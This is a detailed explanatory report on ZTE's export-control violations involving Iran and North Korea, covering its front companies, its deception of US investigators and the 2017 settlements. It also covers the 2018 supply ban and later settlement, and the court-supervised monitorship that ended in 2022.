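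The caution about licences was reasonable. According to OFAC, ZTE supplied Iran with about 21.2 million US-origin items between 2010 and 2016, of which about 275,000, a little over 1%, were on the Commerce Department's control list. Some of these were controlled because of their encryption. OFAC also counted the shipments of uncontrolled goods as apparent violations. Investigators could establish these figures because they eventually got ZTE's shipping records, which Reuters did not have.

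A Reuters reporter visited 8-Star's office in eastern Beijing, where two workers described it as a trading company with business all over the world. The office had little in it apart from several crates of Bordeaux. A man who answered the company's phone refused to discuss the Iranian contract, calling it a "commercial secret".

In April, Reuters reported a second deal in an article that International Business Times ran as *China's ZTE planned U.S. computer sale to Iran*. ZTE and 8-Star had signed an €8 million contract on 30 June 2011 with Aryacell, a company in the consortium that controlled TCI together with the Iranian government. This contract depended far more on American goods than the first. Its parts list included more than 20 American computer products, among them 30 IBM servers, and the IBM items alone came to over €6.8 million before a discount of about 30%.

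ZTE first told Reuters that, as far as it knew, it had not shipped anything under this contract. It then said that it did not intend to and had abandoned the deal after realising that some of the products were under US embargo. This explanation is hard to believe, because ZTE had signed the parts list and its staff had set out the embargo problem for its leaders in August 2011. It is less certain whether ZTE did abandon the deal. The contract allowed termination only if Aryacell broke its terms or could not pay its debts, and the plea papers cover only TCI and Tamin, so they do not settle whether it did.

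### Why 8-Star gave no protection

ZTE's first public failure was not keeping the deal's paperwork secret. A front company like 8-Star can mislead people who see only one part of a transaction, such as a supplier who receives an order or a customs officer who reads a declaration. But anyone who had the TCI contract could see that both ZTE and 8-Star had signed it, and what each company was to do.

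ZTE could hardly have avoided being a party to the contract while it was openly selling its own equipment and collecting the payments. It could have hidden better by having another company sign with TCI in its place, as it did when it returned to Iran in late 2013. Even then, the customer would have needed an accurate packing list, which was also the best evidence against ZTE.

Using 8-Star may even have made ZTE's Iranian sales easier to expose. The company had a small office with crates of wine in it, which was odd for a supplier to a national phone network and gave reporters an obvious subject to ask about. Its name on the Aryacell contract also tied the second deal to the first.

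### What Ashley Yablon told the FBI

In response to the first Reuters article, the Commerce Department subpoenaed the TCI contract and the packing list from ZTE's American subsidiary, ZTE USA, in Richardson, Texas. The subsidiary's general counsel was Ashley Yablon, who had joined in 2011 after working as a lawyer for Huawei.

According to the Washington Free Beacon's *The China-Iran Connection*, FBI agents interviewed Yablon on 2 May 2012 and set out his account in an affidavit. Stabroek News' *FBI probes China's ZTE over Iran tech deals* (2012) reported that he told them ZTE officials had discussed shredding documents, altering the packing list and denying that the list was genuine. According to another part of the affidavit, quoted by Plant Machinery Vehicles, the company considered claiming that the goods had never gone to Iran and that some were in warehouses in China.

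Yablon also described talks in December 2011, before Reuters had published anything. SecurityWeek reported that ZTE had instructed him to work with an export compliance lawyer from its head office to find ways "pursuant to U.S. law" to sell phones with American parts to banned countries. One compliance lawyer proposed setting up companies to buy the parts directly from American manufacturers. Senior managers had approved the search for new front companies about three months earlier, so the plan had apparently reached ZTE's compliance lawyers.

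The affidavit is good evidence that people at ZTE talked about destroying records, since Yablon was well placed to hear it and took a considerable risk in reporting it, but it is not evidence that they destroyed any. The plea papers do not mention any shredding or altered packing list in 2012. They record that ZTE responded to the article and the investigations by shipping several American items back from TCI to China. This would have made a story about Chinese warehouses easier to tell, though prosecutors did not draw that connection.

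Yablon had let the FBI copy his work laptop and believed that the affidavit would stay sealed. In July 2012 The Smoking Gun, a website that publishes legal documents, put nine pages of it online. The Register's *FBI investigates ZTE cover-up allegations* (2012) reported that these pages included the FBI's conclusion that ZTE officials were "engaged in an on-going attempt to corruptly obstruct and impede" the Commerce Department's inquiry. It remains unclear how the website got the document. About a week later the FBI served ZTE USA with a warrant to seize a laptop, probably Yablon's, that the FBI had already copied and returned.

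The leak hurt both the investigation and Yablon, because ZTE now knew who had talked and some of what he had said. That summer, ZTE asked the employees involved in the Iranian sales to sign confidentiality agreements. In The Columbian's *ZTE whistleblower speaks out*, Yablon recalled that when he asked one of the company's lawyers why she was so worried about how the information had got out, she replied, "Because now we can't hide anything."

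He stayed at ZTE for almost three more years. The company told him it had no computer for him, he said, so he worked on paper. He received death threats, and he and his wife went into hiding for a time after turning down the FBI's offer of witness protection. ZTE would not give him a lawyer. After an unsuccessful claim on the company's insurance, he sued ZTE and settled on confidential terms. By the time he left in April 2015, he had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on at least five lawyers. He received no reward, because the programme that pays whistleblowers a share of penalties covers information given to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and he had gone to the FBI. His lawyer said state ethics rules on client confidentiality had prevented him from going to the commission.

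Much of this comes from Yablon himself, who gave his account while promoting a memoir and is sometimes inexact. He told People Newspapers (*Whistleblowing Former Park Cities Attorney Writes Nonfiction Thriller*) that he had found a contract for "hundreds of millions of dollars of spying technology", but the TCI contract was worth at most about $160 million, and much of it was for ordinary network equipment. The core of what he told the FBI in 2012 is more reliable, because he said it years before he had a book to sell and lying to federal agents is a crime.

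### The promise to cut back, and the investigation

The day after the first Reuters article, a ZTE spokesman said the company would curtail its business in Iran. A later statement said ZTE "no longer seeks new customers in Iran and limits business activities with existing customers". Huawei had used almost the same words about its own Iranian business in December 2011. Under its stated policy, ZTE could still do business with TCI and Tamin, existing customers whose contracts had years to run.

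ZTE sent six more consignments to TCI between 31 March and 4 May 2012, containing about $16,400 of American goods, according to the shipment list in the plea papers. This was far less than it had sent the previous summer, but the goods left China after ZTE had made its promise and while the US government was investigating. ZTE did not decide to stop sending new American equipment to Iran until the summer, and it meant the halt to be temporary. It brought back some of the American goods it had sent to TCI, whose contract Reuters had exposed, but none of those it had sent to Tamin, so it seems to have been responding more to the press reports than to the law.

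The Commerce Department later credited its subpoena with slowing the shipments (U.S. Department of Commerce and U.S. Department of Justice, *DOC and DOJ Press Releases ZTE Settlements March 2017*, 2017). The subpoena and the Reuters article came so close together that their effects are difficult to separate. OFAC opened its own investigation in March 2012, and the House Intelligence Committee was already looking into ZTE's dealings with Iran. The FBI assigned counterintelligence agents in Dallas to the case, according to Fierce Network's *Feds boost probe into Chinese telecom ZTE*. Federal prosecutors in northern Texas opened a grand jury investigation, and on 13 August the FBI served ZTE USA with the first grand jury subpoena. The Commerce Department had asked about one contract and one packing list, but the grand jury wanted records of all ZTE's sales to Iran.

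## ZTE's return to Iran and its deception of investigators, 2013 to 2017

ZTE stopped sending new American equipment to Iran for about two years. In November 2013, while a grand jury in Texas was collecting its records, the company decided to resume shipments. By the summer of 2014 it was again shipping American parts from its warehouse to Tehran, this time using a better front company. To protect the trade, ZTE lied to US investigators through its own lawyers until April 2016.

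Nearly all of this comes from ZTE's own admissions. ZTE admitted the facts in its guilty plea and accepted every allegation in a charging letter, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed the violations it alleged. The letter is attached to the BIS *Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation and ZTE Kangxun Telecommunications Ltd*, which approved the company's settlement in March 2017.

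### Why ZTE went back

In mid-2013 ZTE Parsian, the Iranian affiliate, began urging head office to resume business with TCI and with Tamin, later renamed Rightel. Its sales team invited executives to visit and see how hard the customers were pressing. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, ZTE was worried about the penalty clauses in its Iranian contracts and about its performance guarantees. Under such a guarantee, a bank promises to pay the customer if the contractor fails to do the work, and then recovers the money from the contractor. Prosecutors did not say how much ZTE stood to lose.

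The executives who went to Iran that summer took a team of in-house lawyers. When they returned in about August, the lawyers, including the executive vice president who ran the legal department, opposed new shipments. The same department had drafted the 2011 report that called for more front companies. BIS does not give the lawyers' reasons, though the grand jury investigation was an obvious one.

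In November 2013, ZTE's chief executive, Shi Lirong, chaired a meeting of senior managers, after which the company made plans to resume sales to Iran. ZTE paid about $9 million for the American goods it then sent there. To deliver these goods and keep the much larger contracts that depended on them, it risked losing its whole supply of US goods. Its managers presumably thought they were unlikely to be caught, or were more worried about the penalties they already expected from Iran.

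### A front company with a business of its own

ZTE told the head of its Tehran office to find an established company that already sold to Iran. A committee compared the candidates by sales volume, size, cost and willingness to cooperate. It chose Far East Cable, China's largest maker of wire and cable, based in Yixing, Jiangsu province. Prosecutors and BIS called the company "Chinese Company A" in 2017, but OFAC named it in its settlement with ZTE, and BIS did so when it charged the company in 2022.

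Unlike Beijing 8-Star, Far East Cable had a trading history. It dated from 1990, its parent was listed in Shanghai, and it wanted to expand its import and export business. It also knew about the US investigation. OFAC describes it as effectively controlled by ZTE. This probably means that ZTE directed the Iranian shipments, since none of the agencies suggests that ZTE owned any of the company.

ZTE and Far East Cable signed a framework agreement on 2 December 2013, worth about $163 million over three years. On paper it was a domestic sale from ZTE to Far East Cable, and it did not mention Iran. One clause required Far East Cable to obey all export laws, including those of the United States. But ZTE's chairman had authorised the commercial manager of ZTE Parsian to sign, which was unusual for a sale inside China.

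Far East Cable then signed its own contracts with the Iranian operators. Its February 2014 contract with TCI was worth about $95 million and covered three provinces. Its March contract with Rightel covered 553 mobile sites and was worth about $94 million according to BIS, or about $100 million according to prosecutors. Together the Iranian contracts were worth about $27 million to $32 million more than ZTE's agreement with Far East Cable. Part of the difference may have been the front company's fee, though no agency has published what Far East Cable earned.

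TCI would have ordered an American server from Far East Cable, which would have placed a matching order with ZTE. ZTE would have bought the server from its supplier as if for use in China, then taken its own logo off the goods and boxes. Far East Cable would have collected the server from ZTE's warehouse and shipped it to Iran. Both the supplier's records and ZTE's sales contract would have shown a customer in China.

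This was much closer to the "detached" arrangement in ZTE's written plan than its dealings with 8-Star had been. ZTE had signed the 2010 contracts itself, but the new contracts did not mention the company, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Charges Chinese Company With Export Violations, Aiding ZTE* (2022).

ZTE may have made one slip in hiding its role. In the 2017 charging letter, BIS wrote that Rightel had to open a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay, in ZTE's favour, which would have shown ZTE's name to the banks. But the passage closely repeats BIS's description of the 2010 contract, so it may be a drafting error.

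Between July 2014 and January 2016 ZTE prepared 34 consignments for Far East Cable, 24 for Rightel and 10 for TCI. The consignments cost ZTE about $24.8 million, including the $9 million of American goods. Almost all the American goods for TCI, by value, went in three consignments, the largest in April 2015. Goodson and Lincy later found at least 16 of Far East Cable's shipments to Iran in a commercial trade database. A subscriber to the database could have seen them earlier, but would have had little reason to connect a cable maker's exports with ZTE.

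ZTE did not entirely hide its presence in Iran. In November 2014, its founder and chairman met Iranian officials and Rightel's chief executive, hoping to win a larger share of the market.

### Secrecy inside the company

ZTE still did not know how Reuters had learned of its Iranian business in 2012, so it also hid the new sales from its own staff. It replaced "YL", its old code for Iran, with "Qatar", and some documents referred only to the "Middle East". Employees who had worked on the earlier sales were already bound by confidentiality agreements from 2012, which carried a penalty of 1 million yuan, or about $150,000.

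By 2014 ZTE's sales system left out the names of Iranian customers but no others. This would have kept employees from coming across TCI's name by chance, but an investigator with the database who noticed the pattern could have found the Iranian sales by searching for blank names.

### What ZTE told the government

ZTE had hired outside lawyers to deal with the US investigation. At their request it also hired a forensic accounting firm, which searched its computer systems for Iranian sales from 2013 to 2016. The accountants passed their figures to the lawyers, who presented them to the government. OFAC found that neither the lawyers nor the accountants were complicit in the deception.

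On 26 August 2014, ZTE's outside lawyers told federal officials that the company had stopped its business with Iran and was no longer breaking US law. According to BIS, the claimed date of the halt was March 2012. Senior managers had reviewed and approved the statement, knowing it was false. A shipment for TCI and another for Rightel had left ZTE's warehouse a week earlier.

The lawyers repeated the assurance on 2 December, two days after ZTE prepared a $6.4 million consignment for Rightel. They gave it at four more meetings, the last on 18 March 2016. In July 2015 one of ZTE's in-house lawyers also told officials that the company was complying with US law. Prosecutors recorded that this was false but did not say whether the lawyer knew.

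ZTE's lie was more convincing coming from lawyers who believed it. Investigators had little direct access to the records in China, and the lawyers could offer them a professional analysis of ZTE's data. Attorney-client privilege would also normally have kept investigators from asking what ZTE had told its lawyers in private.

The FBI also searched ZTE's American offices three times in October and November 2014, and agents served grand jury subpoenas on several senior managers. According to OFAC, on the day of a search or soon afterwards, someone in the legal department in Shenzhen phoned at least one employee in the United States and told him to leave the country. ZTE kept shipping, and prepared four more consignments for Rightel in November, after the last search.

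### The team that cleaned the databases

In January 2016 the outside lawyers wanted to finish their internal investigation and asked ZTE to give the accountants fuller access to its systems. This threatened to reveal the sales through Far East Cable. ZTE's chief executive told a small group of executives that the accountants must not find any Iranian business after March 2012. (Prosecutors mention three senior managers and BIS four executives.)

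ZTE formed a "Contract Data Induction Team" of about 13 people. The team worked with the sales, procurement and finance divisions to find references to the resumed trade, and removed them from the databases. ZTE then gave the accountants the altered databases, which showed no exports to Iran after 2012.

The company also hid the team's own work. It set the members' email accounts to delete their messages every night until about March, which was not its normal practice. Each member signed a confidentiality agreement with a penalty of 1 million yuan. In 2011 ZTE had offered a reward of 400,000 yuan to encourage employees on its export control project to complete their assignments.

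The lawyers presented what they thought were final sales figures on 8 January and 18 March. Senior managers had again approved the figures, knowing they were wrong. On 29 January, a last consignment for Rightel left the warehouse with about $283,000 of American goods.

The clean-up worked for a time, leaving the accountants with a false database and the lawyers with false figures. BIS charged ZTE with failing to keep or produce invoices, shipping papers and other records of the trade. But the clean-up probably did not destroy all the evidence, because in 2017 prosecutors could list the date and value of each consignment. ZTE must have kept copies of the data or been able to reconstruct it. Far East Cable and the Iranian customers would also have had their own records.

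### ZTE's confession in April 2016

On 6 April 2016 ZTE's outside lawyers told prosecutors that the company's senior managers had lied to the lawyers and, through them, to the government. ZTE had told the lawyers about the scheme and given them permission to report it. None of the three agencies has explained why ZTE confessed or who in the company made the decision.

The timing suggests that ZTE confessed because of the Entity List. BIS had listed the company a month earlier, and ZTE now depended on a temporary licence that BIS could decline to renew. ZTE also replaced Shi and two executive vice presidents in April, which may have made a confession easier. Investigators may have doubted the figures and confronted the company, but there is no published evidence of that.

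The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty* (2017) credits the "dogged determination of investigators" with uncovering the scheme. This seems too generous about the resumed sales. The department wrote only that BIS "later learned" of them, and according to the account agreed between ZTE and prosecutors, ZTE's lawyers disclosed them. By then, the sales had gone on for about 20 months during an active investigation. The investigators deserve credit for putting pressure on ZTE, since the company had little reason to confess without it.

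BIS later pointed out that ZTE had benefited from the deception even after the listing, when it received the temporary licence without having corrected its false statements.

### The shipments to North Korea

ZTE also admitted to 283 shipments to North Korea between February 2010 and June 2015. It built American parts into its own telecommunications equipment and handed the equipment over in China to employees or agents of Korea Posts and Telecommunications, a state-owned company. ZTE knew they would drive it into North Korea.

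BIS does not mention a front company in this trade. The buyer collected the goods itself, so ZTE did not need to arrange an export from China. To show that ZTE knew the parts came under US export rules, BIS cited a supply contract between ZTE's American subsidiary and a major US chip supplier. The contract specified that the products were subject to those rules.

BIS treated each shipment as a separate violation but did not publish the value of the goods. Shipments to North Korea made up almost three-quarters of the violations in its settlement, though the criminal charges covered exports only to Iran.

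### The settlements of March 2017

The US government announced on 7 March 2017 that ZTE had reached agreements with the Justice Department, BIS and OFAC. ZTE pleaded guilty in Dallas on 22 March, according to *ZTE Corporation pleads guilty in Dallas to violating US sanctions laws* (2017), from the US immigration and customs agency, ICE. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* gives the amounts payable.

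| Agency | Offences | Number | US goods covered | Payable | Suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Conspiracy to export unlawfully to Iran, obstruction of justice, false statement | 3 counts | About $32.2 million | $430,488,798 | None |
| BIS | Conspiracy (1), shipments to North Korea (283), evasion (96) | 380 violations | No total published | $361,000,000 | $300,000,000 |
| OFAC | Apparent violations of the Iran embargo | At least 251 | $39,622,972 | $100,871,266 | None |
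| Total | | | | $892,360,064 | $300,000,000 |

The widely reported $1.19 billion includes the suspended $300 million. The Justice Department's share was a fine of $286,992,532 and a forfeiture of $143,496,266. The fine is exactly twice the forfeiture, and the law allows a fine of up to twice the gain from the offence, so the two sides probably treated the forfeiture as ZTE's gain.

OFAC classed the case as egregious and found that ZTE had not voluntarily disclosed the violations. It therefore started from the legal maximum of about $106 million and settled for 95% of it. BIS did not explain how it calculated its $661 million penalty. At the flat maximum of $289,238 per violation, 380 violations would have come to only about $110 million. BIS could also fine ZTE twice the value of a transaction, so it presumably based the penalty on the value of the Iranian contracts and not just the American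 parts.

BIS would waive the suspended $300 million after seven years if ZTE kept to its terms. It also suspended a seven-year denial order on the same conditions. ZTE had to avoid further export violations, submit six audit reports, and keep its export records in the United States or fully accessible from there.

The terms had a possible loophole because they let ZTE withhold information that counted as a Chinese state secret. One lawyer quoted by Goodson and Lincy thought this exception covered "like, everything". BIS tried to narrow it by having ZTE acknowledge that the kinds of documents it had already handed over, such as contracts, invoices and emails, did not contain state secrets, and that the Chinese government had not objected to their release. This gave BIS a useful precedent, though Beijing could still object to future disclosures.

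### Why the agencies' figures differ

The Justice Department's figure of $32.2 million is what ZTE paid for the American goods in 185 shipments to TCI and Rightel. OFAC's figure of $39.6 million covers 251 shipments or warehouse departures and is not limited to those two customers. OFAC refers to contracts with "numerous Iranian companies", and ZTE used three code names for Iranian customers, so most of the extra $7.4 million was probably for goods sent to other companies.

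The two agencies may also have counted American goods differently. OFAC included items on the Commerce Department's control list and uncontrolled items exported from the United States or by a US person. Prosecutors did not define American goods in the plea papers. OFAC's period also ran two months longer, to March 2016. Neither agency has reconciled the totals, so it is uncertain how much each difference contributed.

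Some figures are much larger because they include more than American goods. The goods in the 185 shipments, including ZTE's own equipment, cost the company about $70 million. Goodson and Lincy valued the Iranian contracts at over $2 billion, counting the whole of Tamin's framework agreement.

### Executives and the front company

No ZTE executive had been charged over the Iranian sales by April 2017, according to Goodson and Lincy, and no such charge seems to have been announced since. The plea agreement protected the company from further charges over the same conduct but let prosecutors pursue individuals. *Order* (2022), issued in the same criminal case by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas over a later visa-fraud allegation, lists ZTE as the only defendant.

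The plea agreement required four executives to leave ZTE within six months if they had not already gone. The general counsel, the executive vice presidents for sales and logistics, and Shi had all signed the 2011 report. Their signatures were a convenient test because they were easy to prove, but this test did not cover the chairman, who had authorised the agreement with Far East Cable, or anyone else whose part in the scheme began after 2011. ZTE later sent false letters about disciplining other employees, which led to the 2018 supply ban.

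Goodson and Lincy thought ZTE's change of leadership was too limited. Of the three executive directors ZTE had in November 2015, only Shi had left. Zhao Xianming, who signed the settlements as chairman and president, was one of the two who remained.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not charge Far East Cable until 29 July 2022. Its *Charging Letter* lists 18 violations for causing, aiding or abetting ZTE's exports. According to Export Compliance Daily, the violations ran from September 2014 to January 2016 and involved exports worth more than $9.7 million. Prosecutors valued all 34 consignments at $9 million, so BIS may have used sale prices where prosecutors used ZTE's costs.

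BIS brought the charges more than five years after OFAC had named Far East Cable. The company had 30 days to answer and faced a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, or about $19 million, and a possible denial order. Neither Far East Cable nor ZTE immediately responded to requests for comment, according to the South China Morning Post's *US accuses Chinese cable manufacturer of helping telecoms equipment firm ZTE*. BIS does not appear to have published a settlement or decision, so the charges against Far East Cable remain allegations, although ZTE has admitted its own part in the arrangement.

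## ZTE's false statements about discipline, and the 2018 supply ban

Under the March 2017 settlement, BIS put ZTE on probation for seven years and suspended both a $300 million fine and a denial order. By then ZTE had sent the US government a false letter about how it was punishing the staff behind the Iranian sales, and it sent another that summer. BIS activated the denial order in April 2018, which cut ZTE off from its US suppliers for about three months.

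### What ZTE claimed and what it had done

ZTE sent both letters through its outside lawyers. In the letter of 30 November 2016, about three months before the settlement, it described discipline that it called "self-initiated", including letters of reprimand and cuts of 30% to 50% in employees' 2016 bonuses. It wrote that it had already taken some of these measures and would soon take the rest.

On 20 July 2017, about four months into the probationary period, ZTE wrote to confirm that it had carried out the disciplinary measures against nine named employees. US agents had wanted to interview nearly all of them during the investigation, and three had belonged to the team that removed Iranian sales from ZTE's databases in early 2016.

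Across the two letters, ZTE claimed that it had disciplined or would discipline 39 employees and officials. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018), ZTE had sent none of the reprimands it described in November 2016. It had also paid 2016 bonuses to all but one of the employees concerned, and had paid in full the bonuses it told the government it would cut.

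The Investing.com article *US extends monitor term on China's ZTE for violating probation* gave the number of employees as 35. The difference may be the four executives who had to leave under the plea agreement, since BIS left them out of its findings.

ZTE had also padded the list with people who had resigned long before November 2016, a few as early as 2012 and 2013. ZTE claimed they had left by "mutual understanding" but gave BIS no proof that it had disciplined them. BIS did not count these claims among the false statements.

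### How the truth came out

On 2 February 2018, BIS asked ZTE for a status report on everyone named in the letters, covering their jobs, pay and bonuses since March 2017. ZTE could not easily give another general assurance, because its payroll records would show whether it had cut the bonuses.

ZTE's lawyers told BIS by telephone on 6 March that both letters contained false statements. The company sent the missing reprimands at about the same time. BIS notified ZTE on 13 March that it proposed to activate the suspended sanctions, and ZTE confirmed in its reply three days later that it had made the false statements.

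BIS credited its own request with bringing out the truth. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *United States of America v. ZTE Corporation* (2022), Judge Ed Kinkeade, who supervised ZTE's criminal probation in Dallas, instead credited the monitor ZTE had to retain under its plea agreement. Both may be right. The monitor also audited ZTE's compliance for BIS, whose Dallas office received the first audit report in January 2018, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement* (2018). BIS asked for the bonus records within weeks, so the audit may have prompted the request, though neither BIS nor the judge made that connection.

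### ZTE's defence and BIS's answer

ZTE admitted that the statements were false but argued that lying on purpose would have been irrational, because it would have meant risking a $300 million fine and a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid sending reprimands and cutting bonuses. It wanted BIS to wait until it had finished an internal investigation. In the meantime, it would deduct the cuts it had failed to make from the 2017 bonuses, as far as Chinese law allowed, and try to recover money from certain former employees.

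Managers may not have wanted to punish colleagues for carrying out a policy the chief executive had approved, and whoever gave the lawyers their information may never have checked it. But carelessness does not explain very well why ZTE listed people who had left years earlier.

BIS called ZTE's reasons "red herrings" because more investigation could not make the statements true and ZTE had behaved unwisely throughout the affair. ZTE had kept shipping to Iran after learning it was under investigation, then increased its risk by lying to agents and destroying evidence. BIS saw no reason to think ZTE would have weighed the risks sensibly this time.

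BIS also did not have to prove a deliberate plan. Under the export rules, a company's statement to investigators remains in effect until the company corrects it, which it must do in writing as soon as it has reason to know that the facts have changed. The November 2016 letter therefore counted against ZTE during its probation, even though ZTE had sent it before the probation began. ZTE made no written correction until 8 March 2018.

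### Why a false report about bonuses led to a ban

BIS suspended its harshest sanction, the supply ban, when it punished ZTE for the sales to Iran, but later imposed it because of ZTE's false letters about discipline. The reprimands and partial bonuses were presumably worth little compared with the $32 million of American goods that ZTE had admitted sending to Iran.

The law partly explains why false statements led to the ban. A false statement to BIS is itself an export violation, and ZTE had agreed to answer truthfully as a condition of its probation, so BIS did not need to find another illegal shipment to Iran.

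A more important reason was that BIS depended on ZTE to tell the truth. It supervised the company largely through audits, certificates and disclosures, and most of the staff and records were in China. If ZTE would lie about a bonus, which BIS could check against a payroll, BIS had little reason to believe it about shipments, which are much harder to check.

It also mattered that ZTE lied about discipline, which was supposed to show its employees that evading export controls would have consequences. Instead, some of the people most responsible had received full bonuses and no reprimand, which BIS called "the message ZTE sent from the top".

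The length of the ban is harder to defend. BIS could have activated a denial order of any length up to seven years, but it chose the full seven, until March 2025. It argued that another fine, of $300 million, would not reform ZTE because paying $892 million had not. It did not explain why a shorter ban would not have been enough.

### Three months without US suppliers

The denial order took effect on 15 April 2018 and covered ZTE and its purchasing subsidiary, ZTE Kangxun. It barred companies in any country from supplying them with items subject to US export rules. It also barred anyone from using such parts or software to repair ZTE's equipment, even if the equipment came from another country.

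In early May, ZTE announced that its major operating activities had ceased, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018). In 2016, BIS had let suppliers resume shipments within sixteen days of adding ZTE to the Entity List. This time ZTE got no such relief until July.

WorldECR's *US Department of Commerce terminates denial order for ZTE* describes the parts ZTE lost as essential, but BIS did not identify them in its order. Smartphones were probably among the products most exposed, because many of ZTE's models used Qualcomm processors and most relied on Google's licensed Android software. ZTE's network equipment also contained American chips and optical components. Other companies made some of these parts, but redesigning and retesting a phone around a new processor usually takes months.

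ZTE made a net loss of about 7 billion yuan (roughly $1 billion) in 2018, and its revenue fell by about a fifth. The penalty it paid to end the ban was also $1 billion, so the year's loss does not show what the interruption alone cost.

### President Trump and the June settlement

On 13 May, President Trump announced that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast", and that the Commerce Department had been instructed to get it done. "Too many jobs in China lost," he wrote. According to Thompson Hine, he acted against the advice of US law-enforcement and intelligence officials.

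BIS let ZTE make a further submission about the letters, and on 8 June it approved a new settlement. ZTE had to pay $1 billion within 60 days and place $400 million in escrow at a US bank within 90 days. BIS can take the escrow money if ZTE breaks the terms within ten years. Including its 2017 penalties, ZTE had now paid almost $1.9 billion.

ZTE also had 30 days to replace its entire board and Kangxun's, and to dismiss every executive ranked senior vice president or above, as well as any other executive responsible for the original violations or the false letters. BIS could grant exemptions.

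The main new safeguard was a "special compliance coordinator", whom BIS would select and ZTE would pay for ten years. The coordinator would have a staff of at least six and report equally to BIS and to ZTE's chief executive and board. ZTE agreed not to claim attorney-client privilege over compliance records the coordinator wanted to see. This addressed a weakness in the earlier investigation, when the government had relied on figures that ZTE gave its own lawyers and accountants.

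US officials also gained more freedom to check where American goods ended up in China. For transactions after 2 March 2017, ZTE agreed to checks outside the usual understanding between the Commerce Department and China's commerce ministry. ZTE could still withhold Chinese state secrets, but it had to tell BIS how many documents it withheld and describe each one.

BIS imposed a new ten-year denial order but suspended it, and can activate it to enforce these terms. ZTE gave up any right to an administrative appeal if BIS activates the order, but BIS must still give ZTE notice and a chance to respond.

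On 2 July, the Bureau of Industry and Security authorised limited business with ZTE for a month, according to Thompson Hine. The bureau's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) lifted the ban on 13 July, after ZTE had paid the penalty and funded the escrow account.

Members of Congress tried to undo the settlement. They cited intelligence warnings that ZTE threatened national security, a separate matter from the false letters. The Express Tribune reported that senators had amended a must-pass defence bill to block the settlement. The Senate passed the amended bill in June, but Trump reached a deal with lawmakers in July to drop the amendment, according to The Washington Times (2018). The final act restricted the US government's use of ZTE and Huawei equipment and left the settlement in place.

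### The separate criminal probation

After its guilty plea, ZTE was also put on three years' probation by the federal court in Dallas, under the court's own monitor. On 3 October 2018, Judge Kinkeade found that ZTE's false statements had violated this probation too. He accepted an agreement between ZTE and prosecutors to extend the probation by two years, to 22 March 2022. He also gave the monitor the same powers as the BIS coordinator, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. Court Extends ZTE Compliance Monitor's Term to 2022* (2018).

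The judge later wrote that he had also imposed the suspended $300 million fine. This does not match the BIS papers, which show that the June settlement had already replaced the 2017 penalty with a larger one.

The two supervisors worked alongside each other for several years. Li and Xu (2020), ZTE's chairman and president, named both supervisors in *2020 Export Control Compliance Policy* when telling the company's staff to cooperate.

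| | Court's monitor | BIS coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Guilty plea of March 2017 | Settlement of June 2018 |
| Holder in 2020 | James Stanton | Roscoe C. Howard, Jr. |
| Term | March 2017 to March 2022 | Ten years, to June 2028 |
| Possible sanction | Revoked probation and a new sentence | Loss of the $400 million and a ten-year supply ban |

ZTE nearly faced another sanction at the end of its court-ordered probation. In March 2021 a grand jury in Georgia indicted Jianjun Yu, the director of a ZTE optics laboratory in New Jersey, for conspiracy to commit visa fraud. Prosecutors alleged that he and a Georgia Tech professor had obtained visas for Chinese scientists who were supposed to do research at the university in Atlanta but worked for ZTE. ZTE was not a defendant, according to Fox Business' *China's ZTE exits probation after US court ruling*, but it had promised in its plea agreement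 that neither it nor its subsidiaries would commit a federal felony during the probation.

Judge Kinkeade held a hearing on 14 March 2022. An FBI agent described door records showing that the scientists were rarely in the Georgia Tech laboratory. The government also produced leases for flats that ZTE had paid for near the New Jersey laboratory, and expense forms that needed approval from ZTE in China. ZTE blamed Georgia Tech, whose professor had supplied the false information for the visas. It also argued that a parent company is not responsible for its subsidiary's acts. The judge rejected both arguments and found the allegations against ZTE true. This was not a conviction, because a judge can find a breach of probation on the balance of probabilities.

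The judge nevertheless declined to revoke the probation, citing ZTE's new management and its progress under the monitor. He also doubted that he had the power to punish the company further, since it had already served the maximum five years and paid the maximum fine. He complained that because a company cannot go to prison, ZTE had little reason to cooperate once it had reached those limits. Its probation and monitorship both ended on the day of his ruling, 22 March 2022. Torres Trade Law's *ZTE's Court-Appointed Monitorship Comes to a Close* calls the monitorship the largest criminal one in US history.

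The monitor had also raised concerns more closely related to ZTE's original offence. He reported that the company had not set up compliance programmes at all its subsidiaries and affiliates, had not corrected improper exports of controlled items, and relied on untested or flawed compliance software. Prosecutors told the court that they were not in a position to prove these failings and suggested that the BIS coordinator review them, so the hearing was mostly about visas.

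### Did the reprieve weaken deterrence?

In April 2018, BIS argued that financial penalties had failed to make ZTE honest. Eight weeks later, after the president intervened, it agreed to lift the ban in return for further payments and closer supervision. Another large exporter could reasonably conclude that the United States would not keep such a ban for long, at least if many jobs depended on the company or its government had something to offer.

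BIS's later conduct lends some support to this view. It can activate the new ban if ZTE breaks the terms of its plea agreement or criminal sentence, which forbade it to commit any felony. Judge Kinkeade found that ZTE kept paying for the visa scheme through 2019, well after the new settlement. BIS therefore seems to have had grounds to activate the ban in 2022, but it does not appear to have done so. It may have thought a supply ban too harsh for a visa offence.

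The ban showed that BIS could stop most of ZTE's business within weeks. ZTE got the ban lifted only by paying $1 billion and replacing its leaders. A seven-year ban might have destroyed the company, leaving BIS with no company to supervise. The Commerce Department called the new terms its strictest compliance requirements ever (AJOT, *ZTE Board, Management Changes and Strictest BIS Compliance Requirements Ever*).

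Some evidence suggests that the supervision worked. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, ZTE's compliance programme was "effectively nonexistent" when the company pleaded guilty. By 2022 the parent and all the subsidiaries it controlled had compliance programmes, though the judge questioned how well they worked. In the 2020 policy, Li and Xu forbade all business with Iran, even if it involved no American goods, and told employees how to report concerns directly to the coordinator. The policy shows what ZTE told its staff to do, but not whether they did it.

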